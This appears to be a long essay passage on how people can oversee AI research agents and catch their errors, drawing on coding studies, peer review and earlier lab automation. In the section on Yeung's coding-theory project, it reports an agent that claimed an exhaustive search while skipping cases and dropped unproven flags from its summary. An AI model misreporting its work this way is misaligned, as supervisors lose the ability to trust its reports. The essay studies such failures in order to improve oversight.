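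The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compared each sample's pattern with the one calculated for the target compound and estimated how much of the sample matched.

In 2024, a group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London examined each product and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that automated fitting of diffraction patterns was not yet reliable. They also found that the predictions had ignored disorder. The calculations gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials similar elements often share positions at random, and chemists already knew many of these disordered crystals. Because an ordered crystal and a disordered one can produce very similar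 patterns, software that looks for the new ordered compound may report success when the furnace has produced a known disordered one.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The robots had carried out the syntheses, and the X-ray instrument had measured real samples. But the automated analysis could not establish the main claim, that the compounds were new.

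An experiment rejects a false hypothesis only if the measurement can distinguish it from the alternatives. This qualifies King's view that hallucinations are hypotheses because experiments will reject the false ones. Specialists exposed the A-Lab's problem by reanalysing its diffraction data, which was possible because the original team had published the data. A supervisor of such a laboratory would do well to have an expert reanalyse a few raw measurements by hand before trusting the automated analysis, and to repeat this whenever the laboratory starts work on a new type of material.

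### The price of a physical check

Better measurements still take time. If each of the 1,933 yeast predictions needed four conditions (neither substance, each alone and both together) with ten cultures each, a standard 96-well plate would hold two predictions. Testing them all would take 967 plates and, at 20 hours a plate, one machine running continuously would need about two years and two months. Using several machines or sharing some controls between predictions could shorten this. But yeast is among the cheapest organisms to test, and the system wrote the list in far less time.

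The Chalmers database saved some of this effort. It kept every hypothesis, plan and result in a structured form, and the system used it to detect that an earlier experiment had already covered one it was about to propose. A person could easily miss such an overlap among thousands of entries.

Experiments on human cells take longer than experiments on yeast. For Robin's assay, the team grew retinal cells until they covered the dish, then waited another seven days before adding a drug. The test took about four hours. Animal studies would take far longer, and clinical trials usually take years. Zitnik and colleagues conclude that agents in biomedicine will have to reason over days to months while they wait for results. During that time, an agent must either stop or build on claims that no experiment has tested.

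A supervisor of a yeast laboratory could have a second laboratory repeat a random sample of several hundred growth experiments in a few months. A supervisor checking the claim that a drug treats macular degeneration can audit only the assay results, and has to treat the claim as unproven until a clinical trial has tested it.

Robots can lower the cost of these audits, though they can also add to the number of claims that need auditing. In 2022, King's group used Eve to repeat findings that human researchers had published on breast cancer, and fewer than a third were reproducible. Another laboratory could use a robot in the same way to test the output of research agents, if it had its own cells, instruments and analysis software. If it used the agents' software, it could repeat an error like the A-Lab's and wrongly confirm a finding.

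## Whether human supervisors catch the remaining errors

People have to catch the errors that automated tests and experiments miss. Scientists already do this for one another in peer review, with mixed results. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers separately. Kirgis and colleagues, who summarize both experiments, report that half of the variation in review scores was subjective and that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

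Suppose two committees each accept 25 of the same 100 papers. If both chose at random, they would disagree on about 38. Disagreeing on 25 is better than chance, but it still means each committee rejects about half of the papers the other accepts.

These experiments measured consistency, but two committees can agree on a paper because both missed the same mistake. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers examined the code behind statistical analyses that people had also reviewed, and reported programs that ran without error but computed the wrong quantity. Some had analysed simulated data instead of the real data, which made the results meaningless. The human reviewers hadn't raised these problems.

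Experts do better when they know the question well, as the graders did in the shadow evaluations described earlier, but such a review takes days. Everyday checking is much lighter. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when the work required more expertise. The figure leaves out any checking they did outside ChatGPT.

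### Planted errors in an agent's work

Programming offers a closer test of supervision, because researchers can plant a defect in an agent's code and see whether the person in charge finds it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this with 36 people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least basic Python. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, and two failed the study's automatic tests, with a comment that pointed to the problem. The other two passed the tests but had a silent defect, either breaking a less obvious requirement or failing in an unusual case.

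The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Before handing in the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether her review worked.

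Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference is probably time spent making the repair. When they succeeded, they also spent more of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. But the study had no comparison group reviewing code written by people, so it can't separate trust in the machine from the ordinary difficulty of finding bugs in someone else's code. The functions were also short, and participants had a written list of requirements to check them against. A supervisor of a research project has much more to read, and some of the standards the work should meet may not be written down.

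If she noticed 39% of errors, as the participants did, the 1% limit from a clean audit of 300 results would become about 2.6%.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents was not linked to the share fixed. The exact percentages mean little, because only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part and they rated their own skill. The pattern still favours the critics who want supervisors to know the work first-hand.

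### Bainbridge's argument and the loss of skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a job can make the remaining operators more important but less prepared. The machine takes over the routine work, so the operators mainly watch for rare, serious failures and gradually lose the skills needed to handle them.

A researcher who analyses every dataset in her laboratory sees hundreds of ordinary results, and that experience helps her notice an odd one. If an agent takes over the analyses and calls on her only when something goes wrong, she has to handle the hardest cases without the practice she used to get from the easy ones.

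A more reliable agent can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose a supervisor reviews 20 results a week. If one in ten is wrong, she reviews about two errors a week, but if one in 1,000 is wrong, she reviews about one a year. It is hard to keep looking carefully for something that almost never appears. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others deliberately checked less when little was at stake, which can be a reasonable use of time. But some interviewees said they didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong.

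da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, apply Bainbridge's argument to automated laboratories. An experienced chemist knows how a pipette feels when something is off and when to distrust an instrument. Young scientists who grow up with robots may never learn this, and older ones may forget it. The danger is greatest if scientists also rely too much on the system, because its errors then enter the work just as people lose the ability to recognize them.

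Their opinion piece explains how skill could decline but doesn't measure whether it has. Personal accounts also suggest that skill could decline. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Their experiment suggests that such a loss would matter, at least in programming, but it compared people of different skill at one time, so it can't show whether using agents had lowered anyone's skill.

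Scientists as a group remain wary of AI's errors even as more of them use it. Da Silva and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share worried about AI stating falsehoods rose from 51% to 64%. Worry may lead people to check more, but it doesn't help them know where to look for errors.

### Errors that the final output doesn't show

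Even an alert reviewer can miss an error if she sees only the finished result. *Coding Agents for Coding Theory* (Yeung, 2026) describes a five-week project in which this happened. Yeung used an agent based on Claude Opus 5 to look for large sets of six-letter words, from a four-letter alphabet, in which turning any word into another takes at least three single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements. Biologists can use such sets as DNA barcodes, because a small copying error won't turn one barcode into another.

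The best published set had 114 words, and the project found one with 120. A program can easily verify such a set by comparing every pair of words. Yeung's rules required two separately built verifiers for each result, and the final sets passed.

The errors were in the agent's intermediate conclusions. To make the search manageable, the agent considered only sets with certain symmetries. Early in the project, it reported that it had searched all the symmetries and that the best set had 112 words. But its method could not express some of the symmetries, and the agent had skipped 15 of the 60 cases that the method could express. In other cases, the search software had stopped before proving that its answer was the best. The results file marked those answers as unproven, but the agent left that out of its summary, which was the part a supervisor would read.

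Anyone who had looked at the file could have seen that something was wrong. Three of the cases were mathematically equivalent and should have had the same answer, but the file gave 100, 92 and 8. The correct figure is at least 120. For three weeks, the false conclusion kept the project from searching where there were better sets.

Yeung found two more errors of this kind. In one, the agent tried a type of symmetry four times, never got beyond 112 words and recorded that as the maximum. A separate agent session with a better search program later found the 120-word set using that same symmetry. In the other, the method didn't work for seven-letter words according to the project's notes, but a stronger search later showed that it did.

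All three conclusions were that there was nothing better to find, so the agent produced no set of words for the verifiers to test. Yeung didn't count how many intermediate conclusions the agent had recorded, so the case gives no error rate. It does show that a supervisor can verify every result she receives and still not know what the agent wrongly abandoned.

Missing material causes a similar problem. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) describes a test in which 18 automated judges examined research packages with eight planted faults, without seeing how the packages had been produced. Between 16 and 18 of the judges flagged each fault that made a package contradict itself. Only two noticed that a package didn't say how the data had been divided, and only one noticed that a required results file was missing. A program with fixed rules blocked all eight faulty packages and none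 of the eight sound ones. The test was small, and people might do better than these judges. But any reviewer will have trouble noticing that something is missing without a list of what should be there.

### More work for each reviewer

The amount of work also affects how closely people check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

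By the end, AI had written about 90% of the changes, and output per developer had roughly doubled. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the additional ones were larger. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed or had to fix stayed flat.

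The company could reverse only the mistakes that somebody had noticed, so the constant reversal rate doesn't show that it had been reviewing too much. The rate may have held steady because automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for or because the agents wrote better code, but it could also have held steady because more mistakes went unnoticed. Even at a constant rate, the number of reversed changes grew with output. He and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the increase AI caused, because the developers weren't randomly assigned to use it.

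The result is even weaker evidence about science. Software faults are often discovered when a program crashes or a customer complains, but a false finding may have no users who would notice it. Retractions could therefore stay low for years while errors accumulated. To find out whether lighter review lets more errors through, the company would have to plant defects and compare how many of them reviewers caught at different workloads.

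Data from other software projects also suggest that review is becoming less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes made without detectable AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those made with it. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had on changes in early 2024. Trust in AI therefore doesn't fully explain the decline. Better or more repetitive code could also need fewer comments.

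A person's involvement may even lead others to check less. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that only 1.3% of pull requests written entirely by AI closed without a comment or review. But 79% of accepted changes made by a person and an AI system together received no comment or review from anyone else. Other developers may have assumed that the person had already checked the work. If scientific reviewers make the same assumption about an agent's paper with a scientist's name on it, any parts the scientist did not read may go unchecked.

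Adding AI reviewers doesn't necessarily make the workload manageable. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for reviewing still had trouble with the volume of work. Interviews suggest that the overload led them to adopt the tools, so their continued trouble doesn't show that the tools are useless.

Scientists report a similar backlog. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, surveyed more than 600 scientists. Respondents estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they put most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing number of untested hypotheses and a strong need for ways to verify AI output.

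### What could help

A supervisor can measure her own attention by having a colleague mix results with known errors into the work she audits. If she finds four out of ten, she is probably missing many of the real errors too. This feedback might also improve her performance. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and participants' confidence matched their results no better than before.

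The effect may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. But those 11 tasks involved only six people, and overall, participants did no better after an obvious failure than before one. If alertness fades this quickly, planting a few errors a year would measure a supervisor's attention but do little to maintain it.

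Approval at chosen stages addresses the kind of error Yeung found. He recommends that supervisors recheck settled conclusions on a schedule and that agents record unproven answers as unknown. He also suggests that every batch include a problem with a known answer. In one batch, the search program found a set of only 99 words for a problem where 113 was possible, so he discarded the batch. But the search that missed the set of 120 had passed this test, and he hasn't tested his other suggestions.

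Supervisors can also approve work without checking it, as Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described doing with an agent's commands. Before a project continues, a laboratory could require the supervisor to do something that might expose an error, such as running a case she chooses or comparing the summary with the raw results. Requirements written before the work starts would also help her notice what is missing.

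Displaying many results at once can reveal patterns that no single paper shows. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) built such a display for 103 machine-learning papers by an automated system called FARS. It groups the papers by topic, shows their review scores and tracks recurring criticisms. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons, missing related work or too little statistical testing.

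An AI reviewer supplied both the scores and the criticisms that Pal and Mueller's tool displays, so their agreement is unsurprising. An error that this reviewer can't detect won't appear on the display. Pal and Mueller say the tool helps people decide what to read and does not validate any claim. Their demonstration shows what a supervisor could see with the tool, but a trial would be needed to test whether it helps supervisors find more errors.

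FARS also shows why some laboratories may want to limit output. It wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours. If one expert needed a full day to check each paper, checking those 17 days of output would take about eight months of working days. A laboratory could let the agent produce only as many papers as people can review, or publish only the reviewed ones. Either would waste some of the agent's capacity, which may be acceptable when errors are costly and no automatic check exists. He and colleagues observed rising output but not the effect of capping it, so the case for a limit rests on this kind of arithmetic.

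Continued practice is the most direct answer to Bainbridge. A supervisor could do one project in ten herself, without seeing the agent's version, and then compare the two. This would maintain her skills and give her an independent check on the agent, but it would use up some of the time that automation was meant to save. The link between programming skill and detecting defects gives the idea some support, but doesn't show how much practice is enough.

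The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay proposing that research institutions employ specialists to validate AI-assisted work. They would have more time for checking than a busy laboratory head. But if they only did this, they would be in the same position as Bainbridge's operators, so they would also need to keep doing some research.

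### What 17 scientists would hand over

Ai2, an institute that develops AI models and tools for science, asked 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences about working with AI agents. It published the findings in November 2026 as *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Many of the researchers wanted to delegate time-consuming work, such as administration, writing code, documenting procedures and processing large datasets, and hoped to spend the time saved on fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas.

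The researchers wanted to check how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Several compared AI summaries with the original publications, partly because they feared that a system would retrieve only studies that supported a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and what data it opened. A correct analysis could still be unusable if the agent had read confidential files about study participants.

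The scientists disagreed about which research tasks AI should do. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist refused to let AI suggest research ideas, while an anthropologist thought it could take over routine write-ups of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness when AI reviewed other people's unpublished work.

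Several participants were concerned about learning. An early-career biologist deliberately limited AI use while acquiring skills to teach future students. Another participant asked whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing. Whether a task is suitable for an agent can therefore depend on who delegates it. An experienced scientist might save time by automating a familiar procedure that a trainee needs to do alone.

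Ai2 recruited participants for the 17 interviews from its existing network and calls the study exploratory, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. The participants were also partly describing what they expected from more autonomous agents, not what they had seen agents do.

### Who answers for the result

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that an agent can't be an author because it can't be morally responsible for its contribution. The scientists who use it therefore have to oversee it carefully, disclose what it did, and answer questions and concerns from other scientists and the public.

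This assigns responsibility, but a scientist may be unable to explain a choice she never saw. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that agents can make thousands of decisions without human involvement, and lists who is responsible among the main problems they create for science. The essay described by The Hastings Center warns of a "responsibility gap", in which no person is clearly responsible when an error or fabricated information causes harm. The risk is especially serious in medicine.

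A supervisor can still answer for the decisions she did make, which include choosing the agent, the checks and the size of the audit, and deciding that the results were ready to publish. Readers can judge those decisions only if she reports them. They need to know which claims a person examined, which passed only an automated check, and how many errors the audit found. A statement that "AI assisted with the analysis" would tell them very little. Many researchers would probably accept some duty to report these details, since da Silva and colleagues report that a *Nature* survey of more than 5,000 academics found strong support for disclosing the use of AI.

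A researcher who supervises an AI agent can't pass responsibility for its results on to peer reviewers, who may not have verified the details either. If a published result turns out to be wrong, she has to correct it and find out which of the agent's other results have the same fault. She can do that only if she kept a record of how the agent produced them.

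## What earlier automation in research fields shows

Scientists and doctors already rely on machines for many results that nobody rechecks one by one. Six fields have a record long enough to show what made this possible, how long it took and what still went wrong.

### DNA sequencing

In the 1990s, a sequencing machine recorded DNA as a row of peaks, one for each letter of the genetic code. Software turned the peaks into letters, and people looked over the results and edited them. In 1998, Brent Ewing and Phil Green, in *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. II. Error Probabilities*, described how their program Phred estimates the chance that each letter is wrong. Phred converts that chance into a quality score:

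Q = −10 log10(p)

Here p is the probability that a letter is wrong. A score of 30 means log10(p) is −3, so p is 0.001, or one error in 1,000 letters. The error rate falls by a factor of ten for every ten points added to the score, so Q20 means one error in 100 letters and Q40 means one in 10,000.

Phred bases p on four measurements of the nearby peaks, such as how evenly they are spaced. Ewing and Green took 18 pieces of DNA with a finished sequence, counted how often Phred was wrong for different combinations of measurements, and stored the error rates in a table. They then tested the table on 58 other pieces, and the predicted error rates mostly matched the real ones.

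Scores can match the average error rate without helping anyone decide which letters to recheck. This would happen if a program made 10,000 errors in a million letters and gave every letter a 1% chance of being wrong. Ewing and Green therefore also measured how well the scores separated good letters from bad ones. In one test set, Phred could pick out 52% of the usable letters as a group with fewer than one error in 10,000. In the other, it could pick out only 16%.

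The scores were also less reliable on data that differed from the data used to build the table. Nearly all of that data came from one method of labelling DNA. With a second method, high-scoring letters were wrong more often than predicted, mostly because certain peaks tended to vanish after certain letters.

In 1997, the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA, set its accuracy standard at no more than one error in 10,000 letters for most of the sequence, or Q40 (U.S. Department of Energy, *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*). The standard was this strict because common single-letter differences between people occur about once in 1,000 letters, so a sequence with errors at that rate would be of little help in finding them (Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues, 1999, *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project*).

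Peer review couldn't enforce the accuracy standard, because publicly funded laboratories were supposed to release their data within 24 hours and nobody was likely to repeat most of the work. The sequencing centres therefore audited one another. In an exercise that began in September 1997, two outside centres rechecked each of 37 pieces of DNA, and one piece was the wrong sample. Of the other 36, 22 met the standard even by the harsher of the two reports. Three had more than one error in 2,000 letters and together contained almost half of all the single-letter errors. More than half of the single-letter errors seemed to come from people editing the sequence by hand, so more human involvement might not have helped.

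In a later audit, *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence* (2004), Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues resequenced 34 million letters, about 1.2% of the genome. They found about one wrong letter in 54,000, plus 13 larger errors such as long deletions. The single-letter error rate ranged from about one in 154,000 at the best centre to about one in 25,000 at the worst, a sixfold difference that an average for the whole project would have hidden. They also report that the new sequencing revealed errors that reanalysing the old data could not.

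Seven years after the Human Genome Project set its standard, its 2004 report, *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome*, said that this accuracy "eliminates tedious confirmatory work by researchers". The blog The Panda's Thumb quoted the passage in *A new announcement from the Human Genome Project* (2004).

For single letters, that confidence was largely justified. The more serious errors were in how the pieces fitted together, which a score for each letter can't measure. *FixItFelix* (Behera, LeFaive and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds in GRCh38, a version of the human reference sequence still in wide use. About 1.2 million letters appeared twice by mistake, and in regions totalling about 8 million letters the reference was missing one or more near-identical copies. To analyse a patient's DNA, software matches short fragments to the reference. If the reference contains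 a false second copy of a gene, the software can't tell which copy a fragment belongs to and may miss the patient's variants.

In a test on five medically relevant genes with this problem, standard software found fewer than 1% of the known single-letter variants. After Behera and colleagues masked the false copies, the software found all of the variants. In 2022, 18 years after the project announced that researchers could rely on its data, *The complete sequence of a human genome* added or corrected 238 million letters.

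Medical laboratories have been more cautious about variants they find in patients. Guidelines once required them to confirm each reportable variant by a second method, usually an older one called Sanger sequencing. *Sanger validation of WGS variants* (Kopernik, Sayganova and colleagues, 2025) compared whole-genome sequencing (WGS) with Sanger sequencing on 1,756 variants from 1,150 patients. Sanger sequencing failed to confirm only five, all among the 21 variants with a quality score below 100. A laboratory could therefore have caught every error by rechecking those 21 variants, 1.2% of the total.

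That threshold might do worse elsewhere, because Kopernik and colleagues chose it on the same data. They warn against using it with other software. When they applied a different set of their thresholds to an older dataset, 30 wrong variants passed as high quality. Their test also included only variants the first method had reported, so it did not cover any that method had missed.

Current practice is close to supervision. *How to Read a Next-Generation Sequencing Report for AML and MDS?* (2025), a guide for blood specialists, explains that guidelines recommend a second method in selected cases, such as when a result is ambiguous, close to the detection limit or likely to change treatment immediately.

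### Clinical laboratories

Hospital laboratories let software release blood test results, such as sodium or glucose levels, to doctors without a person looking at them, a practice called autoverification. To check the machines that measure these levels, staff regularly run control samples with known concentrations. Under one common rule, they stop releasing results if a control comes out more than three standard deviations from its expected value.

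A good control result shows that the machine is working, but a particular patient's sample may still be faulty, so the software applies more rules to each result. It can hold back a value that is physically implausible, that came with an instrument warning or that differs sharply from the patient's last result. It can also compare the results of different tests. Albumin is one of the proteins in blood, so a sample can't contain more albumin than total protein. If it seems to, one of the measurements is probably wrong, perhaps because of an air bubble.

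*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes how one American laboratory built up such rules. The share of results released automatically rose from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. Staff still reviewed the exceptions, and the rates of automatic release were lowest for tests that needed manual steps, such as some drug levels. The laboratory extended the rules test by test, rather than starting from a general judgment that the machines were trustworthy, and could tighten any rule that let bad results through.

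Control samples miss errors that occur only in patients' samples. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration warned that high doses of biotin, a vitamin many people take for their hair and nails, can distort some blood tests. It had received a report of a death after a falsely low result on a test for heart damage. A control sample without extra biotin would have passed, and a rule that flags implausible values would not have caught a falsely normal result.

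### Weather forecasting

Weather services have used computer models since the 1950s, and forecasters adjust the output. They can check a forecast against the actual weather the next day, and few fields give such quick feedback.

Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) used two decades of this feedback in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. On next-day forecasts of heavy rain, the centre's forecasters did 20% to 40% better than two American models and 5% to 15% better than the leading European one. But they did not beat the best statistical product, which combined many model runs and corrected their known biases. Software could make many of the same corrections that people made to a single model's raw output.

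Machine learning has since changed the forecasting models themselves. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam and colleagues, 2023) compared Google DeepMind's GraphCast with the main European physics-based model on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them. In February 2025, the European centre began running its own AI model alongside the physics-based one. The GraphCast test compared two computer models, so it doesn't show how much a forecaster could add to either. If forecasters mainly add value by correcting known biases, they will have less to correct as the models improve.

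Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained one version of an AI model on data without any strong tropical cyclones. Overall, it forecast global weather about as accurately as a version trained on all the data, but it could not forecast the strongest storms accurately. A supervisor who looked only at the average score would have missed this difference.

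Automation has reduced forecasters' role in producing routine numbers more than their responsibility for acting on those numbers. Forecasters still compare models, decide when to issue warnings and explain the risks to emergency services.

### Protein crystallography

Crystallographers work out a protein's shape by firing X-rays at a crystal of it. Software turns the scattered X-rays into a three-dimensional map of the protein's electrons, and then adjusts a model of the atoms to fit the measurements. The R-factor shows how badly the model fits:

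R = Σ|F_measured − F_model| / ΣF_measured

F is the amplitude of a scattered wave, either measured or calculated from the model. R is zero when the fit is perfect. A flexible enough model can also fit random noise, which lowers R without making the model more accurate. In 1992, Axel Brünger proposed setting aside some of the measurements, typically 5% to 10%, and never using them to adjust the model. The R-factor calculated on these measurements, called the free R-factor, is like a machine-learning model's error on withheld test data.

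The free R-factor did not prevent one of the field's worst errors. Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on proteins that carry substances, including drugs, out of bacterial cells. The group converted its raw X-ray measurements with its own program. These measurements come in pairs, and the small difference between the two members helps show which of two mirror-image maps is correct. The program swapped the members of each pair, reversing the sign of the difference, so the group built its models into mirror images of the correct maps.

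*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (2009) shows how easily this could happen. It describes an experiment in which the sign was deliberately reversed in data for two other proteins, and the standard statistics hardly changed. For the first protein, one of the most useful statistics was 73.5% with the correct sign and 73.6% with the wrong one. The data for that protein were sharp enough for a person to see the mistake, because only mirror-image amino acids fitted the map. Chang's data were too blurred to show this clearly.

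The free R-factor of the first structure was another warning. It was 45%, at the top of the range for structures with similarly blurred data. The group blamed disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered the figure to 38% but gave the software more freedom to fit a wrong model. The crystals also contained several nearly identical copies of the protein, so the measurements set aside at random for the free R-factor shared information with those used for fitting. For some of the later structures, the group also left out the weakest measurements.

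These choices made the free R-factor a poor guide. The corrected structure the group later published for one of the proteins had a free R-factor of 36%, worse than the 33% of the wrong structure. According to *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, the group seems to have paid more attention to reaching a publishable number than to checking how well the model fitted the map.

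Some specialists had doubts from the start. Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London told Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". In 2006, Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher provided the proof by publishing a sharper structure of a related protein. Chang's group retracted the five papers in 2006 and 2007, by which time other papers had cited them 729 times. Chang said he had not questioned the software at the time.

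The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, now publishes a validation report with each new entry. The report compares the structure's geometry and its fit to the data with those of other entries. Software does most of the calculation, but crystallographers still have to inspect the electron density map for individual structures as part of the check.

### Brain-imaging statistics

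Chang's program misled one laboratory. In brain imaging, a fault in widely shared methods affected many laboratories at once.

Functional MRI scans show changes in blood flow across tens of thousands of small volumes of the brain. Researchers look for clusters of neighbouring volumes that respond to a task, and software calculates how large a cluster must be to be unlikely to arise by chance. The calculation depends on how similar the signals from neighbouring volumes are when they aren't responding to a task.

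Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested this calculation in *Cluster failure*. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest, divided them at random into groups and searched for differences that shouldn't exist. About 5% of the comparisons should have produced a false positive. With three of the most popular software packages, the rate was as high as 70% for some settings. The main cause was an assumption about how quickly the similarity between volumes falls with distance. One of the packages also had a programming error that had gone unnoticed for 15 years.

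"Cluster failure", a 2016 paper on false positives from common fMRI software, initially suggested that the problem could call some 40,000 studies into question. That statement was later corrected, and co-author Thomas Nichols estimated that the most serious form of the problem affected about 3,500. Many of those findings may still be true, because a strong effect would also pass a stricter test. But new studies using the same software could repeat the error.

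The test needed only random groups and resting scans, which laboratories had shared for years. Yet functional MRI was about 25 years old before anyone had validated its most common methods this thoroughly on real data. Developers have since corrected the programming error, and researchers can choose stricter thresholds or shuffle the group labels in their own data to see how large clusters get by chance. People in this field still choose the analysis and interpret the results, but automation made one step of the work invisible to them.

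### Computer-assisted proof

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and used a computer to check each one. Referees could read the argument that people had written, but no one could go through all the computer's work by hand, so mathematicians knew exactly which step they had not checked.

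In 1997, another team published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, but it still depended on a computer. Georges Gonthier settled the matter in 2005 by formalizing the whole proof in a proof assistant, including the parts the computer had calculated. This was 29 years after the original proof.

The Kepler conjecture concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of argument with a large amount of code. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for years, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not fully certify it. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 2005. By then, Hales had started a project to formalize it. He and his colleagues published a list of corrections to the original text in 2010, none of which overturned the result, and finished the formalization in 2014.

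In both cases, mathematicians replaced an exhausting human check with a better automatic one. People no longer have to check the calculation themselves, but they still decide whether the formal statement is the right one.

### What the cases share

People could stop rechecking each of a machine's results when the machine did the same narrow task many times, somebody could check a sample of its results against answers known from another source, and there was a way to recognize doubtful results and send them to a person. Sequencing and blood tests met all three conditions. Their worst failures came from errors that the comparison didn't cover, such as false copies of genes or wrong results caused by biotin in a patient's blood.

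Formal proof is an exception, since a proof checker needs no known answers and works equally well on a new kind of theorem. Crystallography and brain imaging had repeated tasks and well-defined scores, but researchers relied on those scores for years without testing them enough against known answers. A score is therefore good evidence of reliability only if someone has shown that it changes when the result is wrong.

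These cases differ from most of what a research agent does. An agent that investigates a new question may never see a similar one again. The answer may remain unknown for years, and the agent has to decide what evidence would count as an answer. Musslick and colleagues observe that efforts to automate science have mostly been limited to tasks with clear objectives and well-defined parts. Some scientific goals are hard to specify for a machine, such as choosing between two theories when scientists disagree about what makes a theory good.

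An automated step can work as designed and still give poor results if it rests on a wrong assumption. For example, software can choose the experiment from which a scientist should learn the most, given her current model. In some simulations, this did worse than choosing experiments at random because the model was wrong.

Measuring an agent's error rate is also much more expensive. A hospital's blood analyser can produce the 300 results needed for a 1% limit in an hour. The shadow evaluations allowed $3,000 of model credit per question, so 300 research questions would cost up to $900,000 in credit alone. Someone would also have to find the researchers who wrote several hundred suitable unpublished papers. Each new model would need a new audit.

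### Which parts of research resemble them

Even a broad, one-off research project contains many narrow, repeated steps. An agent may extract numbers from papers, label cells in images, clean a dataset or run a standard statistical test. A supervisor can check these steps much as a hospital checks blood tests. She can mix in items with known answers, measure the error rate for each kind of item, and require the agent to refer any item it scores as doubtful to a person.

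Drug screening falls in between. Every candidate is different, but the question is always the same, and chemists can include compounds they already know to be active or inactive. That supports relying on an automated screen to make a first selection, but not to conclude that a compound will help patients.

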